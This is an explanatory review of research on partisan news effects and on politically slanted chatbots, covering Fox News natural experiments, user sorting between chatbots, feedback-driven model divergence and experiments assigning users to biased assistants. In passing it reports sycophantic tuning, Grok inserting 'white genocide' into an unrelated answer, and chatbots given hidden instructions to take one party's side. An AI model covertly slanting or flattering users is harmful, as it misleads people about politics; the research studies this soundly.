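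Whether someone is a "chooser" can change with circumstances. Leeper told some participants that the energy law was moving through Congress and would affect their bills, and told others that it would probably never affect them. In the first group, 88% picked the article that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63% in the second. The alternative also matters. Far more people would presumably pick Arya over a blank screen than over ChatGPT, and those extra choosers may respond quite differently from those who would pick it over ChatGPT. Srinivasan uses a hypothetical case to show that a more attractive alternative can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

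He measures how much people want to avoid a source instead of asking them to pick one. He asks them for the smallest payment they would accept to see it, then draws a price at random. Those who asked for less than the price see the source and receive the full price, so nobody gains by exaggerating. He tested this in September 2025 on 883 Americans, using one-minute ads about gun control. On average, an ad in favour of gun control had no clear effect. Among the third of participants who wanted the least money to watch, it raised the issue by a third of a rank in a list of five priorities. That was one of twelve such subgroup estimates, and its margin of error only just excluded zero, so the study supports the method more than it supports the ad's effectiveness.

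The method cannot cover people who refuse the payment, and with a political chatbot, those may be the people with the strongest views about it. Srinivasan also concedes that there is little direct evidence that choices made in a study predict choices outside it. Someone who agrees to watch an ad for fifty cents may not choose to install an app and talk to it for a year.

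## What research on partisan news found

In the late 1990s, whether an American household could watch Fox News depended largely on its cable company. The channel launched in October 1996 and had to persuade cable operators one at a time to carry it, often in place of an existing channel, so neighbouring towns got it in different years. By November 2000, about a fifth of towns with cable had it. This gave economists a natural experiment, because the rollout split people into groups with and without access almost as haphazardly as random assignment would have.

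### The arrival of Fox News

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where cable companies had added Fox News than in similar towns where they had not. The two groups had shown no such difference before Fox existed, so cable companies had not simply added the channel in places that were already moving right. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the effect at about 200,000 votes nationwide, which was small but probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

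Some of those votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Fox raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts, where it seems to have brought out conservatives. Higher turnout among conservatives helps Republicans even if nobody's opinions change.

DellaVigna and Kaplan also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of Fox's non-Republican viewers who voted Republican because of the channel. The result depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. In surveys, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but viewing diaries showed only 3.5% watching for a full half-hour. The estimated rate is 3 to 8% with the larger audience and 11 to 28% with the smaller one.

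A decade later, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox actually had it. With better records, the estimated effect on the vote fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points. The drop is a little surprising, since this kind of error usually makes an effect look smaller. Fox still appears to have moved votes, but the persuasion rates deserve less trust because they come from the older data.

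By then nearly every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. Someone flipping through the channels is more likely to reach number 25 than number 65. Cable systems often assigned numbers in the order channels joined, and Fox did not have lower numbers in more conservative areas. Its cable number also did not predict how much Fox local satellite subscribers watched. Their line-up was the same everywhere, so a link would have suggested that the cable number reflected local taste. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of the number. For MSNBC, the estimated effect was zero, with a wide margin of error.

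A devoted Fox viewer will find the channel at number 65 as easily as at number 25, so he contributes nothing to the difference between areas where Fox has a low channel number and areas where it has a high one. That difference comes from people who came across Fox while flipping through the channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison includes some devoted viewers, since nobody can watch a channel that the local cable company doesn't carry, but in 2000 almost 30% of Fox's audience were Democrats. We can therefore learn a good deal from these studies about casual viewers but much less about loyal ones, who are the better comparison for people who install Arya.

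Researchers also can't estimate the effect on loyal viewers by scaling up the effect on casual ones. If every 2.5 minutes of Fox a week added 0.3 points, an hour would add about 7 points and the fourteen hours that some loyal viewers watch would add about 100, which is absurd. The effect of each extra minute must fall steeply at some point as viewing increases.

Martin and Yurukoglu built a model to fill this gap. In it, people who watch Fox move right, come to like Fox more, and so watch more of it. They estimate that without Fox on cable, the Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew as Fox's audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. The 2000 estimate is close to the one from comparing towns, but the later estimates depend much more on the model's assumptions about heavy viewers.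 In the model, cable news also increases polarisation by about as much as it rose in surveys over the decade, although that rise was fairly small.

### When people can change the channel

In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Arceneaux and Johnson reported that partisan shows had smaller effects on participants who were given a remote control and could watch entertainment instead. Part of this reduction is dilution, because people who switch away from the show lower the group's average effect. The average would fall further if the people who switched were also the ones the show would have influenced most.

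The marijuana experiment by de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues helps check this because it recorded who would rather have read about groceries. Among those people, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one moved opinion to the right by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.18 SD. The shift was 0.035 among people who preferred Fox, and smaller among those who preferred MSNBC, where it could have been due to chance. People who avoid political news therefore seem about as persuadable as those who prefer Fox, so dilution probably explains most of what happens when they can opt out.

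When the Food Network was the only alternative to political news, 30% of participants chose it, including 42% of those with no party preference. In a pretest that offered several kinds of entertainment, so many people chose entertainment that studying the remaining news readers would have cost too much. Among Republicans, 61% picked Fox and 12% picked MSNBC. Democrats were less consistent, with 45% choosing MSNBC and 24% choosing Fox.

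In Wittenberg and colleagues' education policy experiment, the two measures of preference have opposite implications for polarisation. When people were sorted by stated preference, the other side's outlet slightly persuaded them, which suggests that partisan outlets could bring the two camps closer together. When they were sorted by browsing history, those with the most liberal news diets moved left after reading MSNBC and those with the most conservative moved slightly right after reading Fox, which would push the camps apart.

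The experiment was too small to settle this. It assigned 1,757 people to one of three articles and compared three kinds of news diet, which leaves about 195 people for each combination. A group that size gives a roughly even chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, which is larger than any shift in the marijuana experiment. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers counted only visits to hard news, people with the most partisan news diets did not reliably move in either direction.

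The evidence is stronger that people who follow little news can be persuaded. Among the third of participants who browsed the least news, Fox moved opinion to the right and MSNBC moved it to the left. This is consistent with both the marijuana experiment and the natural experiments on casual viewers. But all of these survey experiments used topics on which the parties were not far apart, so they provide little evidence about whether partisan news changes views on abortion or Trump.

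### Changing people's news for a month

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the political scientists Broockman and Kalla (2025) changed what people watched at home for four weeks. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and almost no CNN or MSNBC, then asked people in those households whether they would watch CNN for money.

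The 763 who agreed watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% of them called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings, provided they could answer quiz questions about the programmes. The rest had been just as willing but were not offered payment. Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022) reports that the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020.

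Andrew Guess, Pablo Barberá, Simon Munzert and JungHwan Yang tested a much lighter intervention during the 2018 midterm campaign. They asked a third of 1,037 internet users to make Fox News their browser's home page for a month, and another third to use the left-leaning HuffPost. The remaining third changed nothing. Tracking software recorded what everyone visited. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust in mainstream* reports that in the first week, the Fox group opened three or four extra Fox pages a day, which took about two minutes, and the HuffPost group opened about one extra page.

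| | Fox viewers paid to watch CNN | Fox or HuffPost as the home page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and beliefs | Less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes | Knew more about current events and were better at spotting invented ones |
| Issue views | More support for voting by mail; little change on policing, climate or race | HuffPost group became more liberal on immigration |
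| Politicians and voting | Trump fell 3 points on a scale of warmth; no effect on vote choice | No major change |
| Trust in news | Less favourable to Fox, no more favourable to CNN | Less trust in the mainstream press, in both groups |
| What lasted | Almost nothing after two months | Lower trust was still detectable a year later |

Broockman and Kalla attribute their results mainly to what each channel leaves out, which they call partisan coverage filtering. That September, CNN focused on Trump's failures over COVID-19, which Fox barely covered. Fox gave more attention than CNN to his part in the agreements between Israel and two Arab states. Fox viewers who switched learned things their usual channel had not covered, and some of them noticed the omissions. Their disagreement with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss ..." rose by 0.20 SD.

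This result fits poorly with the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people dismiss unwelcome information and may even become more committed to their original views. These viewers disliked CNN as much after the experiment as before it, but they still believed a fair amount of what it reported. The experiment leaves out anyone who would refuse to watch CNN for $15 an hour. It also can't separate the effect of watching more CNN from the effect of watching less Fox, because most people had limited viewing time and one replaced the other.

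The viewers may have returned to their old opinions because Fox had been sustaining those opinions and they started watching it again, or because they forgot what they had learned. Almost all of them went back to Fox, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right by comparing them with viewers who stayed away.

The home-page study's headline overstates the evidence that partisan news has no effect on political attitudes, because the study changed people's browsing by only two minutes a day. Even so, that small change lowered trust in the press for a year, and the Fox group kept up its new habit. The researchers had asked people to keep the change for only one month, but in the eighth week the Fox group was still making 3.7 extra visits to Fox a day, while the HuffPost group was down to 0.4 extra visits.

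Other experiments suggest that the CNN result was not limited to September 2020. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that exposed people in Türkiye to online outlets from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of the outlets they were assigned, and their political views became somewhat more moderate.

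A single news item can also affect people's opinions for at least a week. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed participants a short video for or against breaking up big technology companies, or one about making a fried chicken sandwich. They then asked which of nine companies the government should break up. People who saw MSNBC's clip chose 0.49 more companies than those who saw the sandwich video, and a week later the difference was still 0.23. Fox's clip lowered the number by 0.31, but the difference a week later was 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

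### The dispute over partisan media

The political scientist Matthew Levendusky argues that partisan media cause harm by making people who already agree with them more extreme and more distant from the other side. In one of his experiments, two editorials from a participant's own side polarised opinion more than one did, although the second added less than the first. Martin and Yurukoglu's feedback loop describes a similar process that takes place over years of viewing and affects how people vote.

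Markus Prior, another political scientist, points out that when American households had only a few channels, many people watched the evening news because nothing else was on. Cable gave them films and sport, and those with little interest in politics stopped watching the news. On this view, partisan channels have a small audience of committed people whose views can't become much stronger. Prior also found that people greatly overstate how much news they watch, so surveys overestimate the audience. Arceneaux and Johnson's finding of smaller effects among people who could change the channel is consistent with Prior's view.

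In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla addressed the argument about audience size by linking records of what people watched, rather than their recollections, to surveys and voter files. About one American in seven watched at least eight hours of partisan television a month, which PsyPost equates to half an hour on four nights a week. Roughly a quarter of Republican primary voters watched that much Fox alone. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party made up more than half of the partisan channels' audiences. Broockman and Kalla argue that people often start watching for reasons unrelated to politics and get into the habit, even if they don't fully share the channel's slant. Relatively few of the viewers who did share it also watched channels with the opposite slant.

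Television also seems to divide Americans more than the internet does. Hosseinmardi (2022) describes a project that tracked both television viewing and web browsing. Digital Content Next (2022), a trade association of publishers, reports that about 17% of Americans had politically segregated television news diets between 2016 and 2019, compared with about 4% online. People also kept up one-sided viewing for longer than one-sided browsing. Researchers who looked only online therefore missed most of the people in echo chambers, although they were right that few people were in one.

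One in seven Americans is too large an audience to dismiss, and it includes many people who could still change their minds. The critics of Prior's view have the better evidence on this point. But the other six in seven watch less than that or none at all, so even a substantial effect on viewers becomes a small one across the country, as Arceneaux and Johnson would expect. An effect of a few tenths of a point on the national vote is consistent with both positions and is enough to decide a very close election.

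Researchers disagree mainly about what years of agreeable news do to loyal viewers, and no experiment has measured that. Baum and colleagues tested a smaller question, whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, but their results were too imprecise to tell. They calculated that even a simplified experiment would need more than 12,000 participants if the second article had as much effect as the first, and more if it had less. Levendusky may be right that loyal viewers become more extreme, but the evidence comes from short experiments and models. There is considerably stronger evidence that partisan news influences casual viewers and keeps loyal ones from hearing about their own side's failures.

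### From television to chatbots

People watched more Fox when it had a low channel number and read more of it when its site was their home page, and convenience probably matters for chatbots too. An assistant built into a social network, as Grok is on X, can reach people who weren't looking for its politics, and the television studies found that such people could be persuaded. Arya is harder to come across, like a channel at number 65, so mostly its fans will find it. People may also put up with an assistant's slant because it is fast or free, as many Fox viewers seem to put up with Fox's.

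A chatbot can't leave out information as easily as a news channel can. Fox could avoid discussing Trump's mistakes over COVID-19 by covering something else, and its viewers had no way to ask about them. A user can ask a chatbot directly what those mistakes were, and it has to answer, refuse or mislead him. But a user who has never heard of them won't ask, and a conservative assistant can leave him as uninformed as Fox would.

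Television networks also choose which subjects their viewers hear about. The viewers who switched to CNN came to see COVID-19 as more important than the consequences of the racial protests, largely because CNN kept covering it. With a chatbot, the user normally chooses the subject, so the chatbot has fewer chances to change what people think is important. Grok did bring up "white genocide" in reply to a question about baseball, but users noticed within hours.

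Arceneaux and Johnson treated politics and entertainment as competing programmes, so viewers who chose one missed the other. Chatbot users choose an assistant and separately decide whether to ask it about politics. Most chatbot use has nothing to do with politics, but someone who uses Arya only for recipes will already have it at hand when he wonders about an election, and by then he may trust it.

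Finally, everyone who watches Fox at nine o'clock sees the same programme, which is why Martin and Yurukoglu could measure its slant from transcripts. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and it can respond to a sceptical user's objection or drop the point and agree. Two people who use the same assistant for a year may get answers with quite different political slants, so an effect measured on Fox viewers cannot be used to estimate the effect on Arya's users.

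## Whether people choose chatbots that share their politics, and how that changes the chatbots

Americans choose between chatbots partly along party lines, even when accurate answers earn them money. That is the main finding of *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models*, a 2026 working paper by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues summarise that experiment in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), then examine how such choices could change the chatbots.

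### A choice between four chatbots

In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Anthropic's Claude, and later selected one of the systems in a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

The choices of Democrats and Republicans differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in the later, paid task. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

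If people had picked a chatbot only to show which side they were on, payment should have shrunk the gap, because that choice would have cost them money. Many participants probably believed the chatbot that suited their politics was also more accurate. The payment didn't necessarily make anyone more partisan, because participants had already compared the systems and formed preferences before the paid task, and that alone could have widened the gap.

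Overall, 71% of participants returned to a system they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Seeing the brand names made them more likely to return. The persistence values that Törnberg and colleagues report imply that about 77% returned when they could see the names and about 65% when they saw only neutral labels.

Törnberg and colleagues don't report the gap between the parties separately for named and unnamed chatbots. That comparison would show whether people are responding to a chatbot's reputation, in which case the gap would disappear without the names, or to its answers. Other evidence suggests that reputation explains much of the gap. In the blind ratings from 2025, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models. In the 2026 study by Stray and colleagues, people on the conservative side of an issue approved equally of answers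 from Grok 4.1 and GPT 5.4. A Republican who didn't know which model was which would have had little reason to prefer Grok.

People also infer more than politics from a label. When He and colleagues let participants choose a fact-checking bot, 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, perhaps because they thought its sources were better.

Researchers disagree about whether people want a chatbot that agrees with them. Hall writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want a sycophantic AI that would keep them in an echo chamber. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, another essay in the Free Systems newsletter, cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, although those chatbots left them less informed.

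Three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, reported in *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?*, help reconcile these claims. In the first, messages typed by about a thousand people showed little sign that they asked for material supporting their own side, and none that they avoided the other side's. In the second, 970 people reacted to answers that agreed with them, disagreed with them or were balanced. They found the disagreeing answers the least credible, and after reading them they looked for more information on their own side. In the third, 495 people chose more of the arguments they already agreed with from those ChatGPT offered.

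People may ask fairly open questions and still give lower ratings to the answers they dislike. Someone who does this for a few months could sincerely conclude that the chatbot closest to their politics is the most accurate. That would explain why paying people for accuracy didn't remove the partisan gap.

### What Americans use

Outside experiments, most people use the same few products. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, so about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT. The single-product shares in the table's first column come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The other two columns come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 people who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works at the company Profound.

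| Chatbot | Adults who ever use it (Pew, February) | AI users who used it in the past month (Zou, June) | AI users whose main assistant it is (Zou, June) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 24% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Copilot | 17% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 8% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 6% | 34.1% | 7.0% |

Pew's figures imply that about one in eight chatbot users used Claude, while Zou's figure is one in three. Four months of growth might explain some of the difference, but Zou also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and her respondents were probably keener users than most. Pew's figures are the better guide to national chatbot use, while Zou's are more useful for comparing how many people try a chatbot with how many settle on it. In her sample, about two-thirds of the people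 who had used ChatGPT made it their main assistant, compared with a fifth for Claude and a tenth for Grok.

Pew's list leaves out Arya and Truth Search, and even Grok has too few users to have divided the parties much. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% of Pew's weighted sample. Even if all Grok users were in this group, fewer than 18% of the group would use Grok.

Republicans and Democrats appear to use chatbots at about the same rate overall. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the same Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them. But in a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

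Few surveys report the use of individual chatbots by party. EMI Research Solutions, a market research company, found that 56% of Republicans, 51% of Democrats and 49% of independents had recently used ChatGPT. These shares are higher than Pew's for the whole population, so the company's respondents probably use AI more than most Americans do, and a five-point difference in such a survey doesn't mean much. Still, Republicans were using ChatGPT at least as much as Democrats. Political sorting would predict the opposite, because Americans who rated answers blind in 2025 saw a left-wing slant in OpenAI's models.

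On X, anyone can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

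Neither price nor X's overall audience can explain the difference, because both bots answered on X in the same way. Accuracy probably can't either. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok has the advantage of belonging to the site, but that should attract Democrats as well as Republicans.

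Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Republicans who preferred Grok did not get a bot whose ratings favored Republicans. When both bots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The bots' audiences therefore differed by party more clearly than their verdicts did. Perplexity's Democratic audience is a little odd, given that the company supplies the technology for Truth Search, but people who choose by brand may know little about who built each product.

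Political professionals seem more divided by party in their choice of chatbot than ordinary users are. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, based on a 2026 survey of 68 people who work on campaigns, describes Claude as the Democrats' tool, ChatGPT as the Republicans', and Grok as used almost only by Republicans. The sample is very small, and these people think about politics all day. Colleagues on a campaign also tend to share tools, so the 68 answers may reflect far fewer separate decisions.

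### Price, quality and habit

A chatbot can have a partisan audience without anybody choosing it for its politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) attribute partisan differences in AI adoption more to education and occupation than to political identity. Those factors could also explain partisan differences in who uses a particular chatbot. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, but only 7% of users made it their main assistant overall. Its users were also younger and richer than those of the other major chatbots. If programmers in big cities vote Democratic, Claude will have many Democratic users even if they all chose it for coding.

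Users don't always choose their chatbot. In Zou's survey, 28% of paid Copilot plans were personal, and employers or schools provided the rest. For Grok, 87% of paying users paid for themselves. A Grok subscription is therefore better evidence of a user's preference than a Copilot subscription, though people may prefer Grok for reasons other than politics.

Users also tend to stay with the first assistant they use. According to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, people usually encounter AI through one main product and have little reason to compare it with others unless they notice a clear gap in what it can do. Zou found that most users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks.

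Using an assistant may also make people trust it more. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude by using it. But people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it, and people who tried it and disliked it had probably stopped, so a single survey can't show how much of the 35-point difference came from using Claude.

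Politics can occasionally change which chatbots people use. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* relays a report that OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 caused a measurable spike in ChatGPT uninstalls. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same month. In surveys by Epoch AI, the share of adults who had used Claude in the past week then rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.3% in early April. The margins of error overlap, and nobody has shown that the deal brought in the new users. Even if it brought in all of them, the increase was about one adult in 75.

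Current evidence suggests that politics affects people's choice of chatbot most when the options are otherwise nearly equal. They were in the experiment, where every system was a click away, and roughly so on X. They are less equal when someone chooses an assistant for work, pays for it and has a year of conversations stored in it. National shares could still hide some political sorting, because a person can use ChatGPT for spreadsheets and ask Grok about immigration. To detect that, researchers would have to ask people which assistant they use for political questions.

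### How an audience can change a chatbot

Unlike Fox viewers, chatbot users may help to train the product they use, because companies refine models on people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a preference between two drafts. This can visibly change a product that millions of people use. Free Systems recounts that OpenAI had to withdraw one update and promised to rely less on short-term feedback.

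If Republicans gather on one chatbot and Democrats on another, each company may end up training on one side's preferences. The chatbots would then become more different, which would give people a stronger reason to choose by party, and the cycle would repeat. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It requires political identity to influence which chatbot people choose, and feedback from different audiences to change the models lastingly, beyond the particular questions users rated. Users also have to notice the resulting differences and choose accordingly.

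To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same open model, one on feedback from a synthetic audience of 90% Democrats and the other on feedback from a synthetic audience of 90% Republicans. For each of 500 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, the model wrote eight answers, each of which picked one of the listed options. A synthetic Democrat preferred an answer with the option most popular among real Democrats and rejected one with the least popular option. A synthetic Republican did the same with Republican opinion. Fifty synthetic users gave feedback on each question. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

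The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models. They also tried gentler training on two of the models, with smaller adjustments and one pass through the data instead of two.

| Model | New questions the two copies answered differently | The same after gentler training |
| --- | --- | --- |
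| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

In all fifteen runs with the stronger training, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. That consistency is better evidence than the percentages, because training can also make two copies differ by chance. The researchers could have measured how much of the difference was chance by training pairs of copies on the same audience, but they didn't.

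Sometimes the change spread to subjects that the training had left out. The researchers removed one of four areas, such as economic policy, from the training questions and tested the copies on that area alone. Qwen's copies still gave different answers to between a third and two-fifths of the questions, and the differences followed party lines. Mistral's copies did so reliably only on economic policy and welfare, and the results for GPT-OSS's copies depended on the subject and the wording of the prompt.

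These experiments show that political feedback can move a model, but real feedback would probably move it much less. Every synthetic member of a party follows the party's most popular view, so if 55% of Republicans favour one option and 45% another, every synthetic Republican favours the first. The audiences are also far more one-sided than any that researchers have measured among the big chatbots. If two parties of equal size choose between two chatbots, a 20-point gap in choice means that about 60% of each party picks its preferred chatbot and 40% picks the other. Each chatbot then has a 60/40 audience, which leans a quarter as far from an even split as a 90/10 audience does. Törnberg and colleagues describe their set-up as a stress test, not an estimate of today's market.

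They also ran a smaller diagnostic test on Qwen2.5-0.5B to see what happens when companies share feedback. They gradually replaced each copy's audience with synthetic users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

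In a related test, the researchers increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, and divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. They ran each condition only once. Both tests included a condition with 20 users and no pooling, which produced 26.9% divergence in this test and 31.9% in the other. Chance alone can therefore shift a result by five points, nearly as much as each increase in this test, so the test is weak evidence that adding users raises divergence. The drop from 31.9% to 3.8% in the other test is much too large for chance to explain.

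ChatGPT's feedback is already pooled to some extent, because its users come from both parties in similar numbers. A company whose users lean heavily to one side would need outside data to balance them, and rival companies have little reason to share theirs. Pooling also doesn't make a model neutral, because it moves the model toward the average of whichever people the company chooses to count. A shared model could also give each side different answers, which might remove a reason to switch to another chatbot but wouldn't give the two sides the same information. ChatGPT does this slightly when its memory is on, according to Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

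### The simulation

No experiment has followed real users and real chatbots through repeated rounds of choice and retraining, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated the process with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user has a fixed political position x between −1 (left) and 1 (right), with half of the users clustered around −0.4 and half around 0.4. Each model has a position z on the same scale, and all four start close to the centre. Because x never changes, any separation comes from sorting and from changes in the models, not from users being persuaded.

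In every round, each user gives each model a score U:

U = −α × |x − z| + ρ × s

Here |x − z| is the political distance between the user and the model, and α (alpha) is how much the user cares about that distance. The term s equals 1 if the user chose the same model in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and ρ (rho) is the bonus for staying with it. The scores then become probabilities:

chance of choosing a model = e^U / (the sum of e^U over all four models)

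If α and ρ are both zero, each model has a 25% chance of being picked. As α rises, users pick the model nearest to them more often, but not always.

After the users have chosen, each model moves:

new z = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

The average feedback from the model's own users is f, and each user's feedback is their political position plus random noise. The responsiveness η (eta) sets how far the model moves toward its audience in one round. The last term pulls the model back to the centre with strength λ (lambda), and represents a company's efforts to keep its model near a neutral baseline.

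In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. A model at 0.10 whose users average 0.30 moves to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.109. If its audience stayed the same, it would eventually settle at 0.25. Under this rule, a model can approach its audience's politics but never become more extreme than its audience.

### From the choice gap to the spiral

The result depends mainly on α, which the researchers estimated from the experiment with four chatbots. They simplified the choice to two models, one closer to the user's politics than the other, and called the difference between the two distances 2d. Without the bonus for staying, the choice rule gives the probability P of picking the closer model:

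P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2αd))

If everyone in both parties behaves this way, a share P of one party and a share 1 − P of the other choose the same model. The gap between the parties, g, is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. For this formula, that equals tanh(αd), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Its inverse, atanh, recovers α:

α = atanh(g) / d

The gap in the paid task was 19.9 points, so g is 0.199 and atanh(g) is about 0.202. That makes α about 2.0 if d is 0.10 and about 4.0 if d is 0.05. People who care moderately about a clear political difference produce the same gap as people who care a lot about a faint one, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Törnberg and colleagues chose 0.05 and 0.10 as plausible values of d and did not measure them.

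That uncertainty turns out to decide whether the spiral happens. A rough condition follows from the two rules. While the models are still close together, a model's audience leans its way by about 0.41 × α times the model's distance from the average model. (The average user is 0.41 from the centre.) Feedback pushes the model outward only if its audience is further out than the model itself, by enough to overcome the pull back to the centre. Ignoring the bonus for staying, this requires

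α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.41

With the main simulation's values, the early differences between the models grow only if α exceeds about 2.9. They fade if d is 0.10, which makes α 2.0, and grow if d is 0.05, which makes α 4.0. Törnberg and colleagues likewise report plausible scenarios with either outcome. They ran their main simulation with α at 4.0, which they acknowledge is near the top of the range.

In that simulation, the models moved apart and their audiences separated. A model that happened to start slightly to the right usually ended up further right, and the correlation between starting and final positions was 0.974. No company in the simulation had chosen a political position. Most of the divergence disappeared when each model learned from randomly selected users instead of its own. Giving all models the same pooled feedback had a similar effect, and a stronger pull to the centre reduced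 the divergence.

Loyalty has the opposite effect. The main simulation sets the loyalty bonus, ρ, to zero, but the 71% of participants who returned to an earlier choice correspond to a ρ of 1.99. With a bonus that large, people who come to a model partly for its politics tend to stay, so its audience becomes more one-sided over time. This can start the spiral when α alone would be slightly too small. Habit, which keeps most people on ChatGPT today, could help keep the parties on different chatbots if they ever separated.

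The estimate of α also assumes that people respond to the politics of a chatbot's answers. If Republicans choose Grok because Musk owns it, they may do so regardless of its answers. Their feedback could still move Grok to the right, but only until its answers matched its users' politics. That shift would not attract more Republicans, so there would be no spiral. An owner can also change a chatbot much faster, without user feedback, as xAI did when it edited Grok's system prompt in July 2025.

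Törnberg and colleagues say they haven't tested whether users respond to the differences that feedback creates. The choice experiment used existing chatbots that already had reputations, and nobody has been asked to choose between the copies with Democratic and Republican audiences. The researchers suggest asking people to make that choice without telling them which copy is which. If Democrats and Republicans chose the two copies equally often, a necessary step in the spiral would be missing. If they didn't, the experiment would also give a much better idea of how large a political difference people can notice without a brand name.

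## What a slanted chatbot does to people assigned to use it

Most experiments on slanted chatbots assign people to use one instead of letting them choose, so a preference for such chatbots can't explain the results. The experiments differ mainly in the chatbot's instructions. In some, researchers gave it a political outlook and let people ask what they liked, as Gab does with Arya. In others, they told it to change people's minds, as a campaign volunteer would try to do.

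### Chatbots with a hidden outlook

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something close to an undisclosed slant. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and the software added a hidden instruction to everything a participant typed. One example in the paper begins "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" and then specifies which side to take on the topic. Participants knew only that they would be using an AI model.

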